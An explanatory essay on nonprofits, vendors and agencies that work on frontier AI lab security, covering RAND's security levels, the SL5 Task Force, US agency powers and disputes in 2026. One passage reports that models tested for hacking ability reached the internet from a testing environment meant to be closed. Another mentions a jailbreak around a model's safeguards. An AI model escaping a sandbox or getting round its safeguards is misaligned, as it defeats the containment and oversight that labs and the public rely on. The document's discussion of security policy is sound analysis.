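# Security nonprofits between AI labs and government security agencies

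## Why the security of AI labs concerns governments

A few nonprofits write security standards and build prototype defences for frontier AI labs, the companies developing AI models that are among the most capable. They work with the labs and with government security agencies but are part of neither. The clearest example is the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, which began in 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The research organisations RAND and MITRE and the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum do related work. Their common problem is that the labs hold something foreign intelligence services want, and a company alone would struggle to keep a determined intelligence service out.

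### What a thief would take

An AI lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained that stolen weights are valuable because they let the thief skip training, which takes enormous amounts of data, specialised chips and accumulated technique. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for the cost of running a finished model.

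The developer also cannot supervise how a thief uses a stolen model. A lab that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall the copy. RAND noted that by 2024 one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

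Labs also have knowledge that is never stored in a single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. An engineer can reveal such an insight in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. The report identifies 44 ways to steal one, and its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means arranging work so that few people know the whole of anything. Against the most capable states, this could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel, which would affect researchers every day.

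A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of queries and using the answers to train a model that mimics it. This is called distillation. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on US systems (GovExec, 2026).

Stealing a lab's model weights or methods lets a state close a technological gap without the money, chips and time it would otherwise need. Stolen weights are also useful in operations. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The model's developer could cut off the group's access, which would not have been possible if the group had had its own copy of the weights.

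The US government also has reason to care because it is a large customer. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), has written for the Council on Foreign Relations that the national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own. An adversary with a copy of a model could study it at length to find weaknesses in the systems that US officials rely on.

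### RAND's five security levels

The vocabulary for discussing AI lab security comes largely from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including six government information-security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies. It sorts hostile operations into five classes by resources and skill, then lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a route by which someone could get closer to a model's weights.

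Many of the attack vectors on RAND's list are mundane, such as unpatched software and guessed passwords. Others are common spying methods, such as bribery, planting a job candidate, and reading the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap, including a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND kept a vector on the list if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

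The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. Under these scores, eight of the 38 vectors were likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading state operations. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight, and may never have thought about them.

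Each security level is the protection a system needs to hold off one class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it assumes | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
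| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight independent layers |

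A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND defined SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. It also wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," because off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and labs make their money by connecting models to the internet. Reaching SL5 would first require new equipment. RAND suggested a device similar to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards cryptographic keys, but with an interface specialised for machine learning. It added that reaching SL5 would likely take help from the national security community, but the study did not cover what governments should do.

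The scores on RAND's scale approximate the middle of expert opinion and are not measurements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore least certain at the highest levels, which matter most to governments. RAND said the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but they have become common reference points. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the SL5 Task Force's later attempt at an actual standard, takes its central term from RAND.

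### What US agencies can and cannot do for a lab

No single US agency has the job of protecting AI labs. Several have a piece of it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards, including NIST SP 800-53, the government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Private labs can choose whether to use the catalogue. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI works by agreement, and these evaluations examine what a model can do, not whether a spy could steal it.

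The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks, so it probably understands state attackers as well as anyone. But its defensive authority covers government systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the NSA director's role as National Manager for "national security systems", which do not include a company's own data centre. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can offer labs only warnings, advice and services. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and can help get threat information to a company, but much of what it knows is classified, and it cannot make the company act on the information it receives.

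The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the NSA's AI Security Center, the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of War and Energy 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. It suggests sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, help with vetting staff, better physical security for data centres, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone".

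AI labs have hired excellent security engineers, but studying published incidents gives labs a skewed sample of state attacks. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's SL4 therefore calls for people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and most of those people gained that experience in government. Few lab employees hold the clearances they would need to learn about the unpublished attacks.

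The agencies did not build these systems and have had trouble hiring people who understand them. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS repeated, that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". Khan was judging a successor administration, and CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that the government has at least some of the expertise it needs. The limits on the agencies' legal authority are clearer. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that an executive order cannot create new obligations without a statute behind it, and that no statute except the Defense Production Act lets the government force companies to hand over their models. Bills in Congress could change that.

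### Strained relations in 2026

The two sides therefore depend on each other's goodwill, and during 2026 they used up a good deal of it.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

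The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weak points in the order. Major developers could decline to take part. The order does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing budgets. Gathering sensitive model details in federal systems may also give attackers a new target.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood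 the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Officials saw it differently. One told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts because the government never published the letter. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes new export rules.

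The Commerce Department restored access for certain trusted partners on 26 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, after nineteen days. In exchange, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, but said, according to Stratfor, that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Government agencies also treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Atlantic Council observes that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March while Commerce kept up a testing agreement with it.

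The dispute was about who may use a model and how well its safeguards hold, not about stolen weights. But it still matters for preventing theft, because a lab that wants help against foreign spies has to show someone where its defences are weak. After June, the lab's lawyers could reasonably ask what another department might do with that information.

The voluntary framework that the June order called for did little to ease concerns. Officials said they had finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that they would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. At the end of October the administration declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration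 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. The framework itself appears to be a seven-page Word document.

A Semafor columnist defends some of the secrecy, arguing that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does and that the framework's real use is to give officials a head start on what is coming. The columnist adds that a state would want to keep a head start in offensive and defensive cyber operations private. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but answers that export-control rules have published their thresholds for decades, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping the methods of assessment secret. This precedent is persuasive,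 at least on which models the framework covers, because developers could plan around a published threshold instead of having to ask whether their models are covered, as they do at present.

RUSI points out that without a common standard, each lab risks negotiating its terms with the government alone, and a company already out of favour with officials has little leverage to refuse. RUSI is discussing access to models, but the same point applies to protecting them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes that Washington treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That would settle who is in charge, but it would not by itself give officials an understanding of how an AI data centre works, or make a lab comfortable describing its weak points to a government that can switch off its products.

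Somebody has to turn what the agencies know about attackers into requirements that engineers without security clearances can meet, and tell the agencies which requirements the engineers find unworkable. An outside organisation could do both if the agencies trusted it with their warnings, competing labs were willing to talk to it, and it could not punish labs for what they admitted.

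## What makes an organisation an intermediary, and how it differs from a vendor

An intermediary, in this setting, is an organisation that carries knowledge, requirements or trust between frontier AI labs and government agencies and belongs to neither side. A lab's security team is not an intermediary because it is part of the lab, although it may talk to officials every week. A professor who writes about model theft belongs to neither side, but carries nothing between them until someone at a lab or an agency uses the work.

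Scholars have studied intermediary organisations for decades, mostly in fields such as food safety and air pollution. Two of their theories help here, although neither quite fits security nonprofits.

### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, one that makes rules and one that has to follow them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) adds a third. In its model, a regulator writes a rule, an intermediary helps apply it, and a target (usually a company) changes its behaviour. An intermediary is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it relies on independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who do much of the checking. Intermediaries such as auditors also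 tell the regulator when a rule is ambiguous or needlessly expensive, and the regulator may then rewrite it.

Regulators use intermediaries because intermediaries have something the regulator lacks. Abbott and Levi-Faur list operational capacity (the people and the access to get work done), expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. These qualities can conflict. An auditor whom a company pays will probably get access to the company more easily than a stranger would, but will also have a reason to be lenient.

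The theory calls it capture when one party comes to dominate another, and adding a third party creates more ways for this to happen. Companies can capture the intermediary and influence the rules through it. An intermediary can capture the regulator by being the only one that understands the subject. A regulator can dominate the intermediary so thoroughly that companies stop confiding in it. Credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Bank regulators relied on their ratings, and the agencies made very large profits while failing badly in the financial crisis.

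This model is hard to apply to AI labs because there is often no regulator. Abbott and Levi-Faur exclude brokers and matchmakers who work outside any system of regulation, so on a strict reading the SL5 Task Force may not be an intermediary.

NIST is a poor fit for the regulator in this model because private labs are free to ignore its catalogue, SP 800-53, so it creates no obligation for the task force to help carry out. The task force does resemble an intermediary adapting a general rule to one industry, since it wrote its standard as an overlay on SP 800-53. The task force could also be the regulator itself, because the theory counts private bodies that issue voluntary standards, such as the Marine Stewardship Council, which sets standards for fisheries. That role fits the task force when it writes a standard, but fits poorly when the same people explain to a lab what a former intelligence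 official is worried about.

The AI security nonprofits also differ from the model in timing, since they mostly work before any rule exists and the model concentrates on what happens after a regulator has adopted one. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's *Enriching the RIT framework* also stresses how intermediaries are selected and by whom. No government selected the SL5 Task Force. The Institute for Security and Technology brought in the participants and, in the words of its *annual report 2025*, "incubated" the task force. The task force therefore has no official mandate, but it also doesn't depend on one that officials could withdraw.

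The list of capacities and the analysis of capture still apply when there is no regulator. A voluntary standard can be captured as easily as a binding one, and perhaps with less public notice, because it doesn't require a public consultation.

### Guston's boundary organisations

In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999), David Guston, then at Rutgers University, used the term "boundary organization" for an Office of Technology Transfer. He combined the sociology of "boundary work" with principal–agent theory. Boundary work is the continual effort by which people settle what counts as science. Principal–agent theory deals with what happens when someone (the principal) hands a task to someone else (the agent) who knows more about it and whose effort is hard to observe.

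A blurred line between science and politics can lead to better policy, as Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, reported from earlier research. It can also go wrong, when either side starts to mimic the other's habits without thinking. A boundary organisation is supposed to keep the mixing under control. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for one:

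1. It gives people the opportunity to make and use "boundary objects", things that each side can use for its own purposes. A scientist uses a patent to prove who got there first, while a politician counts patents to see whether public research money is producing anything.
2. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
3. It has a separate line of accountability to each side.

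One of the workshop's cases was the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund to support and review research on air pollution. The advantage is fairly clear, since each would have reason to distrust research the other had paid for alone.

RAND's security levels make a good boundary object. A lab's engineers can treat SL3 as a list of work to do, and an official can use the same label to ask which attackers the lab expects to withstand. RAND had a similar aim, which was for people inside and outside a lab to share an understanding of how the lab's security measures translate into actual security.

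The SL5 Task Force also meets the participation criterion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an executive track and a technical track. The executive track includes decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders, data centre operators, chip providers and government representatives. The technical track consists of engineers and researchers. The task force's staff mediate among the participants.

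The task force fits Guston's model of a boundary organisation only loosely on accountability. In that model, the organisation has principals on both sides and survives by satisfying both. No lab or agency appoints the task force's leaders or has a formal right to its work. They can stop taking part, which is a weak form of control, though it would quickly affect a body that depends on busy volunteers.

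Another difference, which the theory was not built to handle, is secrecy. Disputes between science and politics are largely about whose word should count. Labs also have commercial secrets and security agencies have classified material, so someone who understands both worlds may still be forbidden to tell either side what the other knows.

### Five tests

Neither theory settles which side an organisation belongs to, so it helps to ask five practical questions about any that claims to be an intermediary.

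- Who pays? An organisation that would close if one lab or one agency stopped paying is not really separate from it.
- Who owns the output? If any lab can read and use a piece of work, it can become common ground. If a client or the organisation keeps it private, it cannot.
- Who can compel? An organisation that can force labs to comply is a regulator. One that has to do as a lab tells it is a contractor.
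- Who sees confidential material? Without some access there is little to carry. With a great deal of access, both sides will want to know who else gets to look.
- To whom does it answer? This means whoever can replace the leadership, shut the organisation down or block a publication.

The table applies the questions to eight organisations, four of which are described here. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group hosted by OASIS Open, which develops technical standards. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Irregular is a company that sells security testing to labs.

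| Organisation | Who pays | Who owns the output | Whom it can compel | Confidential material it sees | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | Nonprofit funds | The task force, which publishes its standard | Nobody | What participants choose to share | At first the Institute for Security and Technology, later its own chief executive |
| RAND | Gifts for the 2024 report, government contracts for much other work | RAND; free to read, but commercial reuse needs permission | Nobody | Interviews with lab staff and officials; classified material in some government work | Its trustees, and clients for commissioned work |
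| MITRE | Mainly US agencies | Depends on the contract; some work is public | Nobody | Classified government material | Its trustees and the agencies that sponsor its centres |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | The Forum and its members | Nobody | What members share with each other | Member companies |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Sponsoring companies | Published openly | Nobody | Little, since it works largely in the open | Sponsoring companies, under OASIS rules |
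| METR | Mainly donors | METR | Nobody | Unreleased models, by agreement with labs | Its own board |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | The US government | Nobody; it works by agreement | Unreleased models, including in classified settings | The Commerce Department |
| Irregular | Labs, governments and investors | Irregular or its client, by contract | Nobody | Unreleased models | Shareholders, and clients under contract |

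None of the eight organisations, including CAISI, can compel a lab to do anything. The department above CAISI can, as it showed with Anthropic in June 2026. Lacking this power distinguishes all eight from regulators, but not from each other.

Whether an organisation is an intermediary depends mostly on who funds it and whom it answers to. CAISI is part of the government, so it is one of the two sides, however cooperative its methods are. MITRE is a separate organisation, but its main customers are agencies, so it is closer to the government than to the labs. Its work can still give both sides a shared reference. For example, ATT&CK, its public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, influenced how RAND arranged its list of attacks on model weights.

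By contrast, the companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI also direct them. The Forum may still be a good place for labs to exchange warnings, because members know who else is taking part. The money also goes to outside organisations. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the California Institute of Technology.

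METR meets the independence half of the definition well and the other half less well, because it mostly passes on knowledge about what models can do, and only some of that is relevant to keeping spies out.

RAND and the SL5 Task Force come closest to the middle, with qualifications. RAND does a great deal of work for the US government, but gifts from its supporters paid for the 2024 report on model weights, so it makes sense to ask who funds a particular project as well as who funds the organisation behind it. The task force is weaker on access, since it depends on what engineers from the labs and specialists from government are willing and allowed to tell it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attributes some of its uncertainty to limited access to relevant information.

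### What vendors are good at

Irregular differs from a nonprofit on almost every question in the table, and labs rely on it heavily. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Its staff get access to models still in development, work out how someone could misuse them, and look for weaknesses before release, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The company's funding announcement, Irregular (2025), *Irregular Raises $80 Million to Set the Security Standards for Frontier AI*, put its annual revenue in the millions and named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that the company had 50 employees and was negotiating a new funding round at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Its reported valuation in 2025 was $450 million.

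A vendor earns money when labs follow its advice, which can bias the advice even if nobody is dishonest. People who spend their days on one kind of defence come to think that it matters a great deal, and a firm hires and promotes those who think so. If the firm helps to write a standard, the requirements may drift towards what it sells. A vendor also has little reason to recommend a free measure, or to tell a customer that a rival's product is good enough.

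Secrecy is a less obvious drawback of vendors. A vendor's methods are part of what its investors are paying for, and its contracts usually restrict what it may reveal about clients. A vendor might discover that three labs have the same weakness and not be allowed to tell a fourth. Vendors do publish some of their work. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reports that the UK government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, Irregular's framework for scoring how hard a hacking task is. But publishing a method can bring in customers, and a firm will naturally consider that when choosing which methods to publish.

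Vendors can also write guidance collectively. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose participants include Nvidia and Cisco, released security guidelines and open tools (Kerravala, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*). Anyone can inspect the tools, which settles the question of who owns the output but not the question about money, because free guidelines can still enlarge the market for equipment that the participants sell.

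Vendors, however, have some large advantages, including speed. The SL5 Task Force took a year to get from its founding to a preliminary draft, which is quick for a standard but slow for a lab that is about to release a model. Sequoia Capital reports that Irregular's customers praise how fast it works. Sequoia is an investor in Irregular and so has a reason to repeat praise, but Irregular's growing list of clients is consistent with the report. A vendor with investors' money can also hire the specialists it needs, at salaries a charity would struggle to match.

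A vendor has to make its product work, and that is the advantage a nonprofit would find hardest to copy. If a device breaks the customer's systems, the customer complains, withholds payment or goes elsewhere. An organisation that writes a standard doesn't get that feedback. The SL5 draft, for instance, limits how fast data may leave the sealed-off area that holds a model's weights, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. A vendor couldn't sell a product with that side effect to a lab that trains its models that way, so it would find the problem early. But it would also be unlikely to propose the limit in the first place, even if the limit were right.

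Events in the summer of 2026 tested the supposed discipline of the market. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached the internet from a testing environment that Irregular had built and that was meant to be closed. The labs had told the models to look for security weaknesses. Irregular attributed the first three cases to a single fault in the environment. It accepted responsibility for a misconfigured internet exit, but said that the way customers had set up their own software also contributed.

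Experts quoted by CNBC thought the coverage was somewhat overdramatic, but said monitoring could have caught the connection in time to stop the tests. One supplier's mistake had become a problem for four competing labs. Any shared service carries this risk, and a nonprofit whose design every lab had copied would carry it equally.

The same episode shows a vendor doing an intermediary's job. Anthropic discovered the fault first and notified Irregular, and Meta said it had learned of its own case from Irregular. The warning passed from one lab to a competitor through a company that both of them paid. Irregular had commercial reasons to pass it on, since a client that found out later from the newspapers would have been angrier. Irregular also said it would publish a paper with recommendations for safer testing.

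Irregular apparently lost little business over the episode. Nevo told Globes, in *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, that work with the leading labs had deepened. Nevo has every reason to say so, but the investment talks also suggest that business held up. Perhaps the clients judged the fault to be minor and well handled. Or perhaps few other firms could do the work, in which case the threat of clients leaving is weaker than the textbook account of markets suggests.

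### The same advice from three sources

Suppose a lab stores its model weights on servers connected to the rest of its network, and someone proposes a device that physically limits how fast data can leave. In principle, this is a sound idea. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the lab's security staff a good chance of noticing the copying. But the device costs money and will get in the way of researchers, so the lab has to decide whether it faces attackers capable enough to make the device necessary.

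The same proposal, word for word, could come from a vendor that makes such devices, a nonprofit with nothing to sell, or an intelligence agency. The lab's conclusion should depend on how likely that adviser would have been to make the proposal if the device were unnecessary.

Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. The lab starts out thinking it equally likely that the device is necessary or unnecessary.

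| Who proposes it | Chance of proposing it if it is necessary | Chance of proposing it if it is unnecessary | Lab's belief that it is necessary, after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Agency | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two (for the vendor, 95 / 175). The vendor would probably have recommended the device whether or not the lab needed it, so its recommendation barely changes the lab's belief that it needs one. If the same vendor said that the lab did not need one, that belief should fall to 20%, because a seller rarely talks a customer out of a purchase.

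The nonprofit's 30% figure reflects a different bias. An organisation that exists to prepare for the most capable states will tend to suspect their involvement too often, and its staff will not have to work behind the device every day. But it can publish its reasoning so that the lab's engineers can check it for mistakes.

The agency may know of a real operation in which spies stole data in exactly this way, or it may be repeating a habit from classified networks, where nobody has to serve millions of customers. The lab often cannot tell which, because any evidence is secret. A lab that thought the agency was mostly acting out of habit should raise the 10% considerably, which would remove most of the agency's advantage. After the export-control dispute in June, a lab might also wonder whether the proposal served some other purpose.

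This order applies to whether the lab needs the device. It roughly reverses for whether the device works, what it costs and how soon it could arrive. The vendor can bring one to the lab, connect it and sign a contract that states a price. The nonprofit may have built a prototype. The agency may have used something similar for years, but in a building that the lab's engineers are not allowed to enter.

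A sensible lab would therefore ask each adviser for what it is best placed to supply. Agreement among all three would be reassuring, but the lab should first check how they reached it. If the vendor suggested the device at a workshop, the nonprofit wrote it into a draft and an official then read the draft, their agreement reflects only the vendor's opinion.

### Advisers with something to sell

This is a practical worry in AI security because the same people are involved with several organisations. RAND's 2024 report had six authors. Five worked at RAND, and the sixth was Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, now chief executive of Irregular. He had also co-written the interim version in 2023, the year Pattern Labs began. So a founder of a company that sells AI security helped write the scale people now use to measure it, and the report called for much more investment than labs seemed likely to make.

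RAND disclosed the affiliation in the first footnote. The report also had two peer reviewers, one of them from another think tank, and its scores came from consulting many experts, so no single author could easily have distorted the scale. Many suppliers offer much of what it recommends at the lower levels, such as multifactor login and staff training. Irregular is best known for testing models, which overlaps with guarding weights but is a different business. The affiliation is a reason to read the report with some care, especially where it describes how dangerous the attackers are, but it is a weak reason to reject the levels, which anyone can examine and dispute.

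The SL5 standard has more ties of this kind, but looser ones. All six of its authors are on the Institute for Security and Technology's list of the task force's team. Of the 19 people they thank for contributions, six work for companies that sell security products or services: two at Irregular, including Omer Nevo, and one each at ZeroRISC, Lucid Computing, Tinfoil and Automox. Another five work for Anthropic or OpenAI. The authors say the list of contributors is unfinished and that being on it does not mean endorsing the whole document.

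Some of these companies could gain from the standard. The draft calls for AI chips with a built-in root of trust, a protected component that can prove which hardware and software are running. ZeroRISC's business is roots of trust. The draft also calls for chips that keep data hidden even from the computer that hosts them, and Tinfoil sells AI services that use a related technique called confidential computing.

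A vendor trying to steer the paper would probably have left out some of its passages. The paper names shortcomings in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also describes how a lab could, without the chip maker's help, restrict which programs may run on a chip, though the engineering would be more complicated. For links between buildings, it requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's device cannot expose everything. This means buying two devices instead of one, but it also means that no single supplier can meet the requirement alone.

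The lab employees on the list also have interests, though they sell no security products. A lab gains from a standard that it has nearly met, or that a smaller competitor could not afford to meet. If labs secured such a standard, then in Abbott and Levi-Faur's terms the target would have captured the intermediary. The labs' interest deserves at least as much suspicion as the vendors', because the standard would apply to the labs.

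The defence of all these arrangements is that these companies have the expertise. Few people have designed a root of trust or attacked an unreleased AI model, and most of those who have work for someone who profits from it. Excluding them would leave retired officials, academics and the nonprofits' own staff, who might write a principled standard that no factory could meet. According to the SL5 paper, security features in chips take years to develop, and labs must talk to chip makers while designs are still open. Anyone planning around those schedules would probably have to ask the companies involved.

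This is a convincing argument for consulting vendors, but a much weaker one for letting them settle the requirements. A chip designer can judge whether a feature is possible by 2028. But whether a lab needs that feature depends on the threat from spies, and the chip designer may know no more about that than anyone else. Keeping the two questions separate depends mostly on who writes the requirements and how. A requirement leaves room for competitors if it describes what a device has to achieve rather than how a particular device works.

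Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, are thanked in both the RAND report and the SL5 standard. Where the two documents agree, the agreement therefore reflects to some extent the views of the same people, and disclosing the overlap does not change that. These people's interests can also change. Venables, for example, has since become a partner at Ballistic Ventures, which invests in security companies.

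The task force may soon produce vendors of its own. Lisa Thiergart, who led it with Philip Reiner at the Institute for Security and Technology, has since left to become founder and chief executive of Security Level 5. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls it an "AI Security Tech Lab", which could describe either a charity or a company. The group is building prototype data centres in coordination with frontier labs. It wants recruits who could become founders, and it expects the project to offer many openings for new organisations.

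Someone at an intermediary could help write a requirement, build the first device that meets it, and leave to start a company selling that device. Labs might be better off, since the device can't protect them unless someone manufactures it. But the founder would have known the requirement before any competitor did, and might have influenced its wording. Publishing the design would reduce that head start, and so would having people with no stake in the company write the next version of the requirement.

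## Bringing labs and agencies together and passing information between them

Before the SL5 Task Force could write requirements, it had to persuade engineers from competing labs to discuss their defences with each other and with people who understood foreign intelligence services. A nonprofit with no secrets of its own gets much of its knowledge from such conversations.

### The SL5 Task Force

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner started the task force in March 2025. Reiner was chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, and Thiergart had founded the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Two months later, in a conference talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people that the two were "quietly running".

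The group grew quickly. A web page from the Institute for Security and Technology puts it at about 50 participants, and the March 2026 draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives 100 in the technical track alone. The institute's *2025 Annual Report* gives over 100 for both tracks together. The totals are therefore approximate, and none shows how many participants did much of the work.

The technical track has five working groups, which cover machines (mainly AI chips), networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The executive track steers the project and looks for obstacles to it. Both tracks aim to make it possible for a lab to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Competing labs can agree on that more easily than on a promise to adopt SL5, because no lab has to slow down first.

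Staff vetting shows why both labs and agencies need to be present. The government usually relies on security clearances to keep spies off the staff. Thiergart argued in the talk that clearances take too long for AI companies and that many of the labs' technical staff, perhaps including some in critical posts, are not US citizens. This was an informal impression from dealing with the companies. Thiergart also thought that restricting access to information as strictly as most US insider-threat programmes do would reduce the labs' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

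The task force responded by proposing a private vetting scheme with five tiers, in which people with more access to sensitive models undergo deeper checks. The draft standard leaves open whether any private scheme can be good enough without government help, and the discussions could not give companies access to government records.

It is unclear how much of the government took part. The draft mentions "government security specialists" in the technical track and government representatives in the executive track. Of the 19 people it thanks by name, it identifies only two by a government post, and both had left: Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, and Steven Hernandez, formerly chief information security officer at the US Agency for International Development. The list includes only people who wished to appear on it, so serving officials may have taken part without being named.

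Former officials can say whether a defence would hinder a capable state, but they cannot commit an agency to anything, and their knowledge goes out of date. Being thanked does not mean that a person endorses the standard, so Joyce's name on the list does not show that the NSA approves of it.

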